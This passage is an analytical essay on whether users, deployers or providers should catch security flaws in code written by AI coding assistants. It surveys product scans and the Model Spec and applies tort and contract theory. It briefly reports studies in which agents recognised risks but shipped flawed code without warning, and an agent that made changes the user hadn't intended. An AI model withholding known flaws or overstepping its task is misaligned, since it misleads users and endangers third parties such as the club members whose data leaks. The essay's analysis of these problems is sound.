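GitHub's cloud agent, a version of Copilot that works on GitHub's servers and delivers its code as a pull request, checks its code without the user having to ask. As GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the agent scans its new code with CodeQL, looks up newly added packages in a database of known vulnerabilities, and searches for passwords and keys. It tries to fix any problems it finds before a person reviews the work. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the checks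 are free and on by default. A repository's administrators can switch off individual checks, for example if CodeQL takes too long on their project.

In June 2026 GitHub extended these scans to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex when they work inside GitHub repositories. The announcement, *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), credits the checks with preventing "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025. The checks evidently catch some flaws, but GitHub doesn't say how many pull requests the agents opened or how many flaws the scans missed, so we can't tell what share of flaws they catch.

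CodeQL would probably flag the organiser's function, because joining text into an SQL command is a well-known mistake. It can't determine who should be allowed to add a member. The cloud agent also runs Copilot's code review, which uses a language model and might raise that question. But GitHub's *Application card*, a guide to the Copilot agents and their limits, warns that this review may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes.

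The protection depends on where the agent works as well as on the model. In the same guide, GitHub lists automatic scanning as a safeguard of the cloud agent but not of Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal on the user's own computer. Copilot CLI's main safeguard is to ask the user's permission before it changes a file or runs a risky command. This protects the organiser's laptop but not the club's members, because adding the vulnerable sign-up function is an ordinary file change that the organiser will approve.

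Flaws already in a project also get different treatment from new ones. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a service in which someone assigns an existing alert to Copilot, which writes a fix, reruns CodeQL and opens a pull request, usually within two to four minutes. An organisation needs a Copilot licence and one of GitHub's paid security products to use it. Rerunning CodeQL confirms that the alert is gone, but not that the flaw can no longer be exploited.

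### A reviewer that the user has to install

Claude Code has a more elaborate reviewer, but it comes as a plugin that someone must install. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* explains how it works. Suppose the organiser has installed it and Claude writes the unsafe function:

1. When Claude saves the file, the plugin searches the new text for risky commands, such as `eval`, which runs text as code. Anthropic's examples don't include joining text into SQL, so the function might pass.
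2. When Claude finishes its reply, the plugin collects everything that changed and sends it to a second instance of Claude, with instructions to look only for security problems. Anthropic lists injection among the flaws that this stage can catch.
3. If the second instance reports the flaw, the plugin passes the report to the first, which fixes the code. The organiser sees both the report and the fix.
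4. When Claude later commits the code, a further review reads the surrounding files to decide whether anything suspicious is really dangerous.

The second instance starts without the earlier conversation, so it can't be swayed by a user who vouched for the code in that conversation. An instruction to find problems might produce more false alarms, as alarming context did in the tests by Shahriar and colleagues. Anthropic says that reading the surrounding files keeps false alarms low in the last stage, but it gives no figures.

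The plugin never blocks a change, and the review after each reply runs at most three times in a row before Claude hands control back to the user. The two reviews that use a model work only in a folder tracked by Git, a program for recording versions of code. Elsewhere the plugin skips them without a message in the conversation, which could easily happen to a beginner. An organiser who keeps the sign-up page in an ordinary folder would get only the search for risky commands. The explanation is in a log file that the organiser has no reason to open. A commit review that finds nothing also produces no message, so the user can't tell a clean result from a skipped review.

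Anthropic offers the plugin on every plan, but its model reviews count towards the user's allowance. A user can expect about one review for every reply that changes files and a deeper one for every commit. If Anthropic turned the plugin on for everyone, the biologist with her private list of samples would use part of her allowance on reviews she hardly needs. That may be one reason the plugin is optional, although Anthropic gives no reason. In a team, a colleague can enable it in the project's shared settings, and an administrator can enable it for a whole organisation, but the club organiser has no colleague or administrator to do this.

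Claude Code users can also type `/security-review` to have Claude check the changes they are working on. Anthropic's *Automated security reviews in Claude Code* recommends running the command before committing significant changes, and describes a second tool that, once configured, reviews every pull request automatically. With the command, users still have to ask for each review. With the second tool, nobody has to remember to ask, but the organiser would still have to decide to set it up.

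Companies have offered their more powerful reviewers first to customers who are likely to have security staff. Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security as a limited preview for its Enterprise and Team customers, with faster access for people who maintain open-source projects. It is meant to catch flaws that scanners with fixed rules often miss, such as broken access control. OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* describes a similar reviewer that connects to a GitHub repository, works out how someone might attack that particular program, and tries to confirm each flaw in an isolated environment before proposing a fix. Confirming flaws should remove many of the absurd reports that a beginner can't judge. But OpenAI's preview is open only to some of ChatGPT's paid plans, and someone has to connect the repository. TechRadar's *OpenAI releases Codex Security to spot the next big cyber risks* presents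 the product as a way for security teams to spend less time sorting through findings, but the organiser has no security team.

### Before a beginner publishes

Lovable builds applications for people who describe what they want in ordinary language, so its customers resemble the organiser more than GitHub's do. In *How Lovable protects your apps automatically*, Lovable (June 2026) acknowledged that too many customers lack the expertise or patience to deal with security, and announced a scan that runs automatically before an application goes online.

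According to Lovable's documentation, that scan checks the rules that decide who can read or change each row of the database, looks for packages with known critical vulnerabilities, and checks whether outside AI assistants can use the application's tools without signing in. The first check could matter a great deal to the club, because a missing rule might let any visitor download the whole list of members.

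The automatic scan doesn't read the application's own code. Lovable gives examples of what it misses: trusting whatever users type, weak checks on who can do what, and keys left in the code. The organiser's function has the first problem, and a page that lets any stranger delete members has the second. A more thorough scan looks for both, but the user normally has to start it. Only Enterprise customers can schedule it.

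The thorough scan is free, but the time it takes may deter users. According to Lovable's guide to its Security view, the automatic scan takes seconds and the thorough one usually takes three to 13 minutes, which is a long wait for someone who has just pressed "Publish".

A simple comparison shows how much it matters who starts a scan. Let *a* be the share of users who start a thorough scan, *t* the share of flaws it finds, and *q* the share that a quick automatic scan finds. The automatic scan finds more flaws across all users if

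*q* > *a* × *t*

About 5% of the professionals whom Mousavi and colleagues observed deliberately asked their assistant about security. If 5% of users started a thorough scan that found every flaw, it would find 5% of all the flaws. An automatic scan that caught one flaw in ten would find twice as many. Lovable's users probably start scans more often than 5% of the time, since the publishing window links to the thorough scan and pressing a button is easier than thinking of a question. But the formula assumes that both scans look for the same flaws. Lovable's automatic scan has a *q* of about zero for mistakes in the application's own code, so finding those mistakes depends on how many users start the thorough scan.

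When the automatic scan finds a critical problem, Lovable usually makes it hard to overlook. If the application uses Lovable's own database service, pressing "Publish" opens a window with options to fix the problem or publish anyway. Each finding includes a plain-language explanation of what could happen. A company's administrators can block publishing until the critical findings are resolved, and this setting is on by default for new Enterprise accounts. The strictest default therefore applies to large organisations, while someone working alone can click past the warning.

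Lovable also adjusts some of its warnings according to who can open an application. If only people in the customer's own workspace can, the thorough scan lowers many findings from "critical" to "warning", except for exposed passwords and keys and flaws that another website could exploit. This is close to what the biologist needs, and Lovable doesn't have to guess how skilled she is.

On Lovable, asking for a security review in the chat can cost more than pressing the button to run a scan. Scans are free, and each account has ten free fixes, which become available again a day after use. A request in the chat uses credits for both the question and the explanation. Lovable nevertheless advises people with live applications to ask for such a review "now and then, even when nothing looks wrong". That is sensible advice, but hardly anyone in the studies of real conversations made a habit of asking.

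Replit, which also runs a service for building applications with AI, similarly separates automatic package scans from an audit of the whole program before publication. Packages are easier to scan automatically because they can be checked against public lists of known vulnerabilities, which don't include the mistakes in a sign-up page that an agent has just written.

| Product | What runs by itself | What someone must set up or start | What costs extra |
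|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Scans and a model's review of the code it writes | Automatic fixes for existing alerts | Those fixes require further licences |
| Claude Code | No separate security review until someone installs or configures one | The plugin, the typed command and reviews of pull requests | Model reviews use up the allowance, and one pull-request reviewer requires a Team or Enterprise plan |
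| Codex Security | Nothing until someone connects a repository | Scans of a whole repository or of commits | Available only on certain ChatGPT plans |
| Lovable | Checks of database rules, packages and access to tools | The scan of the application's own code | Questions in the chat, and fixes beyond the free ones |

### What OpenAI wants its models to volunteer

A provider can also train the model to raise a problem. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The organiser's request is one such situation, because it asks for a function that adds a name and doesn't mention strangers who might abuse it.

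*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the most relevant passage. OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more carefully. A vulnerability in a public sign-up page is an overlooked consequence.

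OpenAI is less definite about how the model should respond: "When appropriate, GPT can surface these considerations". "Can" permits a warning without requiring one, and "when appropriate" leaves the model to decide. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. A reminder to reflect may be enough for that user, who wrote the email and knows how angry it is, but the organiser can't reflect on a flaw that nobody has mentioned.

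Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Spec, an honest and transparent model tells the truth about what it knows, what it has done and what it is unsure of. This arguably rules out recognising a risk and handing over the code without mentioning it. It is less useful if the model never checked the code, because then it has no known flaw to disclose.

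Care, another of the values, includes attending to the people affected, following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Competent programmers use placeholders whether or not the customer has heard of SQL injection, and the club's members are among the people affected. Care is therefore a stronger reason than honesty to write secure code by default and to give an unrequested warning where the code isn't secure. An earlier edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) already listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals.

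OpenAI also warns against the opposite mistake of a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Mowshowitz takes the guidance to mean that the model should warn people who are about to do something foolish but still let them do it. That approach suits a decision that belongs to the user, such as the organiser's choice of who may join the club, but fits poorly with an assistant that refuses to finish a program until the user deals with a flaw.

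The strength of such a default also depends on how easily other instructions override it. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, while context alone can override its guidelines. If security warnings were only a guideline, an agent might take a long technical prompt to mean that the user didn't want them. The agents that Deng and colleagues tested already reintroduced known flaws more often when given detailed technical instructions. A user-level principle would apply until the user, or a company that had built the model into its product, said otherwise.

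Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Difficult cases include whether to warn a user who has ignored the last three warnings, and whether to mention a small flaw in a program that may or may not stay private. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Under either approach, the model has to decide what to do in these cases, and users will see only the behavior that training produces.

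OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by the German site KIberblick in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). An older finding is consistent with this admission. GPT-4o gave no warning about most of the vulnerable code it wrote for Chen and colleagues in 2025. Counting warnings again after the October revision would show whether the new wording has changed anything.

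### Who has to review the result

Companies that automate some of the checking still assign the final check to the user. Lovable's documentation tells customers, "You are still responsible for your app’s security", and suggests considering a professional review if the application handles sensitive data. Anthropic tells users of its automated reviews to keep reviewing code by hand. GitHub makes users responsible for "reviewing and validating" what its cloud agent produces, and tells Copilot CLI users to review all of its output thoroughly.

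These instructions describe the tools fairly, since every scanner misses some flaws, but they depend on the user being able to do the reviewing. In its description of an older tool for fixing security alerts, GitHub says that developers often have little training in secure coding, so fixing the alerts takes them substantial effort. It also says in its guide to the Copilot agents that mistakes in AI output may be hard to detect. GitHub is therefore asking people to find mistakes that, by its own account, many of them will struggle to recognise.

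The mismatch is greatest in GitHub Spark, a preview product that builds and publishes whole web applications for people who don't write the code themselves. According to the same guide, Spark can't hold a conversation, and its agent outputs only the application's code. So it can't add a warning below the code or answer the question "is this secure?". All it can do by default is write secure code in the first place. GitHub says Spark's hosting follows good practice but acknowledges that the generated code may contain vulnerabilities, especially ones common in the training data. Its advice for applications that manage personal data is to "always review and test the generated application thoroughly". Someone who chose Spark because they can't program would have to take the code to another assistant, or to a person, to follow that advice.

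GitHub's guide also tells customers to evaluate the legal and regulatory obligations that may apply when they use an AI platform. A large company can give this job to its lawyers, but the organiser, who stores other people's email addresses and may well have legal duties of their own, has nobody to give it to. The guide's instruction also doesn't settle who is liable if the addresses leak, especially towards the members, who never agreed to anything GitHub wrote.

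Builders do help customers with compliance paperwork. Replit notes that compliance programmes often require evidence of which packages an application contains and how its owner tracks and repairs vulnerabilities. Lovable can export a list of an application's packages in a standard format that other security tools can read. The list helps a company answer an auditor, and it would let the organiser prove that every package in the sign-up page was up to date, but it wouldn't show that a visitor can approve their own membership, because that mistake isn't in a package.

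## Who ought to carry the burden

Lovable, Anthropic and GitHub all leave the final check of the code to the user. Writing that into their documentation doesn't make the user the right person for the job. People who want the companies to do more appeal to users' ignorance, the cost of preventing harm, the purpose of defaults, and honesty. These arguments have different weaknesses, and they don't all support the same remedy.

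### Dangers the user has never heard of

The argument from ignorance starts with someone like the club organiser, who has never heard of SQL injection. Each of its premises faces an objection:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Nobody can request a check for a danger they haven't heard of | "Is this secure?" covers dangers the user has never heard of |
| It is unfair to give people a duty they can't meet | People who offer something to the public have a duty to find out what could go wrong |
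| A duty to ask falls hardest on those who know least | Experts hardly ever ask either |

The objection about "Is this secure?" is largely right, at least for new code and recent models. When Deng and colleagues asked an agent for something "ready for production", known flaws reappeared less than half as often. So a user who only vaguely suspects a problem can still get help.

But hardly anyone acts on such a suspicion. None of the 14 engineers whom Bappy and colleagues observed mentioned security in their first prompt, although they knew plenty about it, so ignorance can't explain the omission. The argument is therefore a reason not to blame the organiser, but it doesn't excuse the engineers. A default that helps them has to be justified by how people behave rather than by what they could fairly be expected to know.

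It is fairer to expect the organiser to act on a warning from the coding assistant than to expect them to ask for one, because the warning is how they would learn that they had a duty at all. The objection that they had a duty to find out is stronger than it may seem. The organiser is collecting other people's email addresses and might reasonably be expected to wonder whether the addresses are safe, just as a café owner whose customers get food poisoning can't plead that they had never heard of salmonella. But a new café owner usually learns of the duty from an inspector, or at least a form, whereas the organiser has only the coding assistant to tell them.

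Experts rarely ask, but they can still find the flaw when they read the code. Bappy and colleagues call the result a "troubling asymmetry": the people best able to catch an assistant's mistakes already have strong security knowledge, while those who rely on the assistant most may be least able to judge its work.

People's habits can change, but instruction alone may not get everyone to ask for honest criticism. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Ortloff and colleagues, who found that non-experts have increasingly adopted expert precautions such as two-factor authentication over the past decade. They did so mainly because products became easier to use and institutions required the precautions.

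### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone describe the idea and its influence on Italian courts in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. Calabresi wanted the law to keep down the combined cost of accidents, preventing them, spreading the losses and running the courts, which means that some accidents are not worth preventing.

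An older rule from the American judge Learned Hand makes the trade-off explicit. A person is negligent if they leave out a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss if it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of sign-up pages like the organiser's leak their members' details, and that each leak does $1,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 per page. Suppose also that the organiser's time is worth $15 an hour, and that 100,000 people ask the same provider for such a page:

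| Precaution | Cost per page |
|---|---|
| The organiser takes a ten-hour security course | $150 |
| The organiser spends ten minutes asking for a review and getting the flaw fixed | $2.50 |
| The provider spends $100,000 training its model to use placeholders | $1 |

The course costs more than the harm it prevents, so by Hand's rule the organiser isn't negligent for skipping it. The other two precautions are worthwhile, and having the user ask costs only slightly more than the provider's solution. Based on cost alone, someone could defend leaving the task with the user.

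Under Calabresi's test, as Pardolesi and Tassone quote it, the court should consider more than price and look for the party "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on the result. The organiser can act for $2.50 but doesn't know about the 2% or the $1,000, and so sees no reason to spend the money. The provider can test how often its model makes the mistake.

The same test gives a different answer for missing authorization, because only the organiser knows who may join the club. The arrangement that takes the least effort is for the assistant to ask and the organiser to answer. The test therefore divides the task according to the kind of flaw, rather than moving all of it to the provider.

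One objection is that the provider will recover its dollar through its prices, so the biologist with her private list of samples helps pay for the club's security. Calabresi regarded spreading the cost this way as an advantage because it works like insurance. Few customers would mind at a dollar a page, but they might mind more if the provider ran a slow, expensive review after every reply.

Coleman (2005) raises a deeper objection in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, a philosopher of law and former student of Calabresi's, thinks Calabresi changed the question. Courts used to ask whether one person should compensate another for a particular harm. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general, and treated their costs as what mattered most. Coleman points out that someone could just as well have started from wrongs or people's rights, and finds Calabresi's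 book weakest on justice and fairness.

Suppose the easiest way to protect the club's members were for each of them to sign up with a throwaway email address. If the task went to whoever could do it with the least effort, it would fall to the members, who have done nothing wrong and didn't ask anyone for software. Most people would reject that result, which suggests that comparing effort is a good way to divide the work among the organiser, the deployer and the provider, but not to decide who owes something to whom.

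### Who made the sign-up page?

Governments already recommend something close to Calabresi's answer for ordinary software. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a 2023 guide from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries, urges software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. It recommends that products be "secure by default", meaning that they protect against the most common attacks without extra setup or charge, much as new cars come with seatbelts.

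CISA particularly criticizes hardening guides, the instructions some makers publish so that customers can make an unsafe product safer. Customers may have trouble finding them, and some assume extensive security experience. Others don't work even for a customer who follows every step. Millions of customers repeat work that a few manufacturers could have done once. A security paragraph for users to paste into their prompts is a kind of hardening guide. Andročec's experiment suggests that such a paragraph can reduce scanner findings by about a third, but only for people who know about it and use it.

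CISA states that its principles also apply to makers of AI systems, but its guide is about the security of the maker's own product. A provider could protect its customers' accounts perfectly, and so satisfy much of the guide, while its model wrote pages that any visitor could break into. The principles cover the sign-up page only if we treat the code an assistant writes as part of the provider's product.

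Even if the organiser, rather than the provider, counts as the manufacturer, the guide gives the provider a reason to make safe code easy to get. The organiser could count as the manufacturer because the organiser publishes software that other people use, and CISA's sample tactics for manufacturers include parameterised queries, the fix that the sign-up function needed. But this would give a volunteer at a local club the same duties as a large software company, which is hard to take seriously. CISA admits that smaller manufacturers may struggle, and wants the industry to make the tools and procedures for safer products widely available, and a coding assistant is one of those tools.

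Researchers in usable security, who study why people find security tools hard to use, reached a similar conclusion about programmers ten years ago. In *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, Green and Smith criticised the designers of cryptographic libraries for treating programmers as experts who ought to know better. They argued that a typical software engineer can't be expected to have the specialist knowledge needed to avoid every trap in cryptography, and that designers should build libraries for normal developers. If it was fair to ask this for professional engineers, it is even fairer to ask it for people who can't read code.

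But a well-designed library makes the safe choice without knowing anything about the club. Green and Smith give good reasons for an assistant to hash passwords and use placeholders without being asked. Those reasons don't extend to decisions that belong to the organiser.

### Who should have to speak up

Contract lawyers have long argued about a related problem, which is how to fill the gaps that every contract leaves. The law fills them with default rules, and the obvious default is whatever most people would have agreed to. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that some defaults, called "penalty defaults," have a different purpose. A better-informed party won't like them, so that party has a reason to reveal what they know.

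The standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill sent away its broken crankshaft and stood idle because the carrier delivered it late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, since nobody could expect a carrier to foresee them. Under that rule, a customer who stands to lose an unusual amount has to tell the carrier so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

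Suppose that assistants point out serious flaws by default. An expert who doesn't want this only has to write one line: "Only I use this program, so don't mention SQL injection." If assistants stay silent by default, the organiser won't know to ask for warnings, which can leave them exposed for as long as the page is online.

The theory behind penalty defaults is disputed. In a symposium on default rules, the economist Maskin's *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* examined whether they have any theoretical justification. Maskin seemed to claim that they are inefficient, while Eric Posner argued that contract law doesn't contain any. Ayres replied to both. Posner's point matters little here, because a software company can adopt whatever default it likes. Inefficiency is the more relevant worry, because if nearly all users were experts, making each of them opt out would waste a lot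 of time to protect the few who aren't.

Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow raised a different concern in the same symposium. They note the conventional view that people can get stuck with a bad default when it is hard to change. An assistant's default is easy to change, provided that the product follows the instruction. The users who would get stuck are those whose assistant withholds criticism by default, because they would have no reason to change it.

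A more awkward problem is that speaking up, or failing to, may not reveal what the theory needs it to. Adler, in *Hadley reprise*, discusses "pools", in which people with different private information behave the same way, so their behaviour doesn't reveal that information. Adler agrees with Ayres and Gertner that pools aren't inevitable and that a penalty default can often work. But a pool is easy to imagine here. A beginner tired of long replies and an expert may both type "no warnings please", leaving the assistant unable to tell them apart.

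It would help if users could turn off warnings only about specific flaws, because someone who asks for no warnings about SQL injection must at least have heard of it, while anyone can ask for no warnings at all. If the assistant accepted such a request only after naming and explaining the flaw, the request would be some evidence that the user understood it. The biologist would have to read a warning once before she could turn it off for good.

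We could also penalize the provider when its assistant leaves a serious flaw in the code without mentioning it. That would certainly make providers warn users, but they would probably also put a page of general warnings under every answer to protect themselves, and users would soon stop reading it. Any such rule would have to count only warnings that identify the flaw.

### The painter and the fuse

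Suppose a customer hires a builder only to paint a spare bedroom. An old fuse box on one wall has a piece of wire in place of a fuse, so an overloaded cable could overheat and start a fire. The builder notices, paints round the box, and goes home without mentioning it. Has he misled the customer?

Probably not. The customer never supposed that the painter was inspecting the wiring, and so learned nothing false from his silence. We would still think badly of him, because one sentence could have prevented a fire, but what he lacked was care for the people in the house. Small changes to the story bring honesty into it:

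- The customer asks, "So my daughter can sleep here tonight?" and he answers, "Yes, all done."
- He put the wire there himself, and hands over the room as finished work.
- The customer has heard from his firm that its builders always report hazards.

In each case the customer has good reason to believe that the room is safe, and the builder knows that it isn't. If the builder had never looked at the fuse box, he would have nothing to disclose, although in the second case he could hardly have fitted the wire without knowing about the danger.

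Both versions occur with coding assistants. When a user brings a script with a disabled certificate check and asks about a stray line break, the assistant is like the painter. When the assistant writes the organiser's sign-up function, the flaw is in its own work. If it also says the page is ready to publish, that is close to saying "all done". The assistant therefore has a stronger reason to warn users about flaws it wrote, and an even stronger one if the provider advertises that its assistant looks after security.

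A default based on honesty, however, covers only what the assistant has recognised. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the records showed that the agent had recognised the risk in only about a fifth of the runs in which the flaw came back. A provider could also meet a duty of honesty more easily by having its models check less, since they would then have fewer known flaws to report.

A provider could also satisfy honesty with a disclaimer. "I haven't checked this code for security" may be true, and it prevents the false impression that silence might create, but it doesn't fix the page or tell the organiser what to do next. For a model to look for flaws, we also need the painter's other duty, which is to care what happens to the people in the house.

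### The case for leaving the task with the user

Many programmers would say that checking the code is their job. One engineer interviewed by Bappy and colleagues thought that "a person should crosscheck it themselves", because the person knows how the program should work and the AI doesn't. Another treated the assistant as a colleague who is "slightly a junior engineer", to be trusted but not completely. On this view, a professional who publishes code without reading it can't complain that nobody warned them.

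That is a fair standard for professionals, but the comparison with a junior engineer doesn't justify silence. Even though a senior engineer should review a junior's work, a junior who saw a flaw in the code and kept quiet would still be in trouble. A third engineer in the same study wanted his agent "to be more critical of the user's opinion". An engineer can accept responsibility for the final product and still want colleagues, or tools, to mention problems.

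Professionals also now work outside the fields they know. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI newly lets them do, and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach. Choudhuri argues that AI provides the skills for such work more readily than it can assess the results, so developers have to supply the judgment. The games programmer who builds a first website knows no more about web security than an organiser does, and may not realise it.

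Employers share the responsibility, because an engineer who has no time to review code can't be solely responsible for reviewing it. One of the engineers complained that many executives push AI without understanding its vulnerabilities. Bappy and colleagues also cite research by Widder and colleagues, who found that money worries, workplace culture and company incentives limited what software engineers could do about ethical concerns.

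A separate objection is that an assistant should respect the limits of what the user asked for. One engineer in the study wanted "full control over the code it generates". Another had taken away his agent's permission to write files because it kept making changes he hadn't intended. A user who asks for a new button colour can reasonably be annoyed if the assistant starts rewriting the login system. But this objection is mostly about changes, and mentioning a problem with the login system leaves the decision to the user. In an existing program, respect for scope therefore favours telling the user about a problem over silently fixing it. When the assistant is writing code from scratch, the user hasn't chosen the unsafe version of the function, so there is no choice to respect.

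Deployers can reasonably object that they know the setting better than the provider. A company that teaches web security needs programs with deliberate flaws. A bank may already send every change through its own scanners and want all the findings in one place. Lovable can see whether an application is open to the public. A provider that trains one model for all of them can't know this, so deployers need room to adjust what the assistant reports and when. But deployers also have a commercial interest in a product that feels quick and pleasant, and the people harmed by a leak may not be their customers. That is a reason to limit how much a deployer can switch off.

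### Losing the skill to notice

If assistants notice the problems, people may never learn to notice them for themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers, all with at least a year of regular Python use, completed two tasks using the Trio library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz. Anthropic, which published the experiment, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

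The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test a skill close to spotting flaws. If juniors who learn with assistants get worse at finding faults in code, the next generation of reviewers will be weaker, and a default that relieves juniors of another check might make this worse.

However, the experiment compared having an assistant with not having one, and people are going to have assistants, so the choice here is between assistants that mention flaws and assistants that don't. How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, and those who left the coding to it scored below 40%. The participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked the better questions. Still, a warning that explains why a name box is dangerous is closer to an answer to a conceptual question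 than to finished code, and the user can learn from it in a way they can't from a silent fix.

Making users ask for criticism wouldn't necessarily protect their skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, and people requested it more often when it cost them less. Help given only on request can evidently still replace thinking, although people who were already struggling may also have asked for it more.

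Outside the laboratory, the link between AI use and learning depends on who is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-like practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The study's explanation is that people who qualify for such contests use AI to add to their practice, while others use it as a substitute. However, very good programmers may also differ from other users in many other ways, and the study shows only an association.

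*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) is similarly cautious. Experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI while their unaided ability stays flat or falls, but the results vary a lot with how the interaction is designed, and no one has shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Design may offer a partial remedy. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which gets people to think about their own thinking, reduces how much they hand over to an assistant.

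For an apprentice programmer, the best default might be a hint, such as "There is a security problem in how this function builds its command. Can you see it?" The organiser isn't trying to become a programmer and would find that infuriating. Loss of skill is a good reason to let schools and employers choose a version that teaches, but not to leave a flaw unmentioned on a page that is about to go online, because the members would bear any harm while the organiser learned.

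### People who never typed a prompt

Most arguments for leaving the task with the user assume that the user bears the consequences. A biologist who ignores a warning about her own list of samples risks her own work, and adults are entitled to take that kind of risk. The organiser is taking a risk with other people's email addresses. Those people didn't choose the assistant, see the code or accept anyone's terms.

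Pardolesi and Tassone describe an Italian case with the same structure. A girl was severely injured when she fell against the glass wall of a school gym during a lesson. The school began to install unbreakable glass only afterwards. In 2003 a court in Venice held the education ministry liable. The judge argued that the cost should fall on whoever could best control the risk and invest in reducing it. The girl could not have protected herself, except perhaps by giving up the class. The club's members are in much the same position, because the only sure way to keep their addresses out of a badly built database is not to join.

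A user who tells a coding assistant "don't bother me with warnings" can waive their own protection, but not that of other people the code may affect. The ability to switch off criticism makes a noisy default tolerable for experts. Users should have broad freedom to do so only when no one else is at risk.

It also affects how we should weigh the drawbacks. An expert who loses a minute to a false alarm has a real complaint, and many such minutes could outweigh a rare leak. But the expert also benefits from the assistant, while the members may get nothing from it that a paper list wouldn't have given them.

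### Four ways to divide the task

The whole task could go to the user, the deployer or the provider, or they could share it according to how much harm a flaw could do and to whom:

| Who has the task | SQL injection in the sign-up page | Deciding who may join | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The organiser has to ask or spot it | The organiser has to think of the question | Few people ask, and many can't spot it |
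| Deployer | A standing instruction or a scan can catch it | The product can ask before publication | Some deployers won't bother, and some gain from staying quiet |
| Provider | The model writes the safe version | The model can ask, but may not know whether it matters | One policy has to suit very different users |
| Shared by severity | The provider prevents it by default | The assistant asks and the organiser answers | Someone has to judge severity, and each party may rely on the others |

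Leaving all the responsibility to the user is the weakest option, since it depends on a habit that even well-informed engineers mostly lack. Giving it all to the provider would fix the organiser's function, but the provider can't decide who belongs to a club. Giving it all to deployers works well on a platform like Lovable, but badly for someone who uses a provider's own chatbot, where the deployer and the provider are the same company.

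The arguments best support dividing the burden by how serious the flaw is. The provider would train its models to write safe code by default and to report any serious flaw they leave or notice. The deployer would decide how and when to present minor flaws and run whatever scans suit its customers, but it could not hide serious risks to third parties. The user would answer questions about what the program is for and decide whether to act on the warnings.

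Severity would have to depend on who uses the program and whose details it stores, which the assistant can often find out by asking. Some users will give the wrong answer, and a few will lie to get rid of the warnings. Those who lie know what they are doing and are largely to blame for the result. Someone who builds a private tool and publishes it a year later is harder to protect, and the product would need to ask again at publication.

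In any shared arrangement, everyone may assume that someone else has checked. Skitka suspected that sharing a task with a computer had a similar effect in the flight simulator. "Security is everyone's responsibility" would invite the same mistake. Each party needs a job that others can confirm was done. They should be able to see, for example, whether the model wrote the placeholder, whether the scan ran, and whether the user answered the question.

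Some flaws will get through even if everyone does their part. Economists use "residual liability" to mean liability for the losses that remain when nobody was careless. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) revisit Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider and treat the allocation of this liability as a separate tool for influencing behaviour. If the organiser carried all of it, clubs might go back to paper lists. If the provider did, users would have little reason to avoid collecting addresses they don't need. Splitting it would give both some reason to limit the damage, the provider by looking for flaws that its models still miss and the organiser by storing less.
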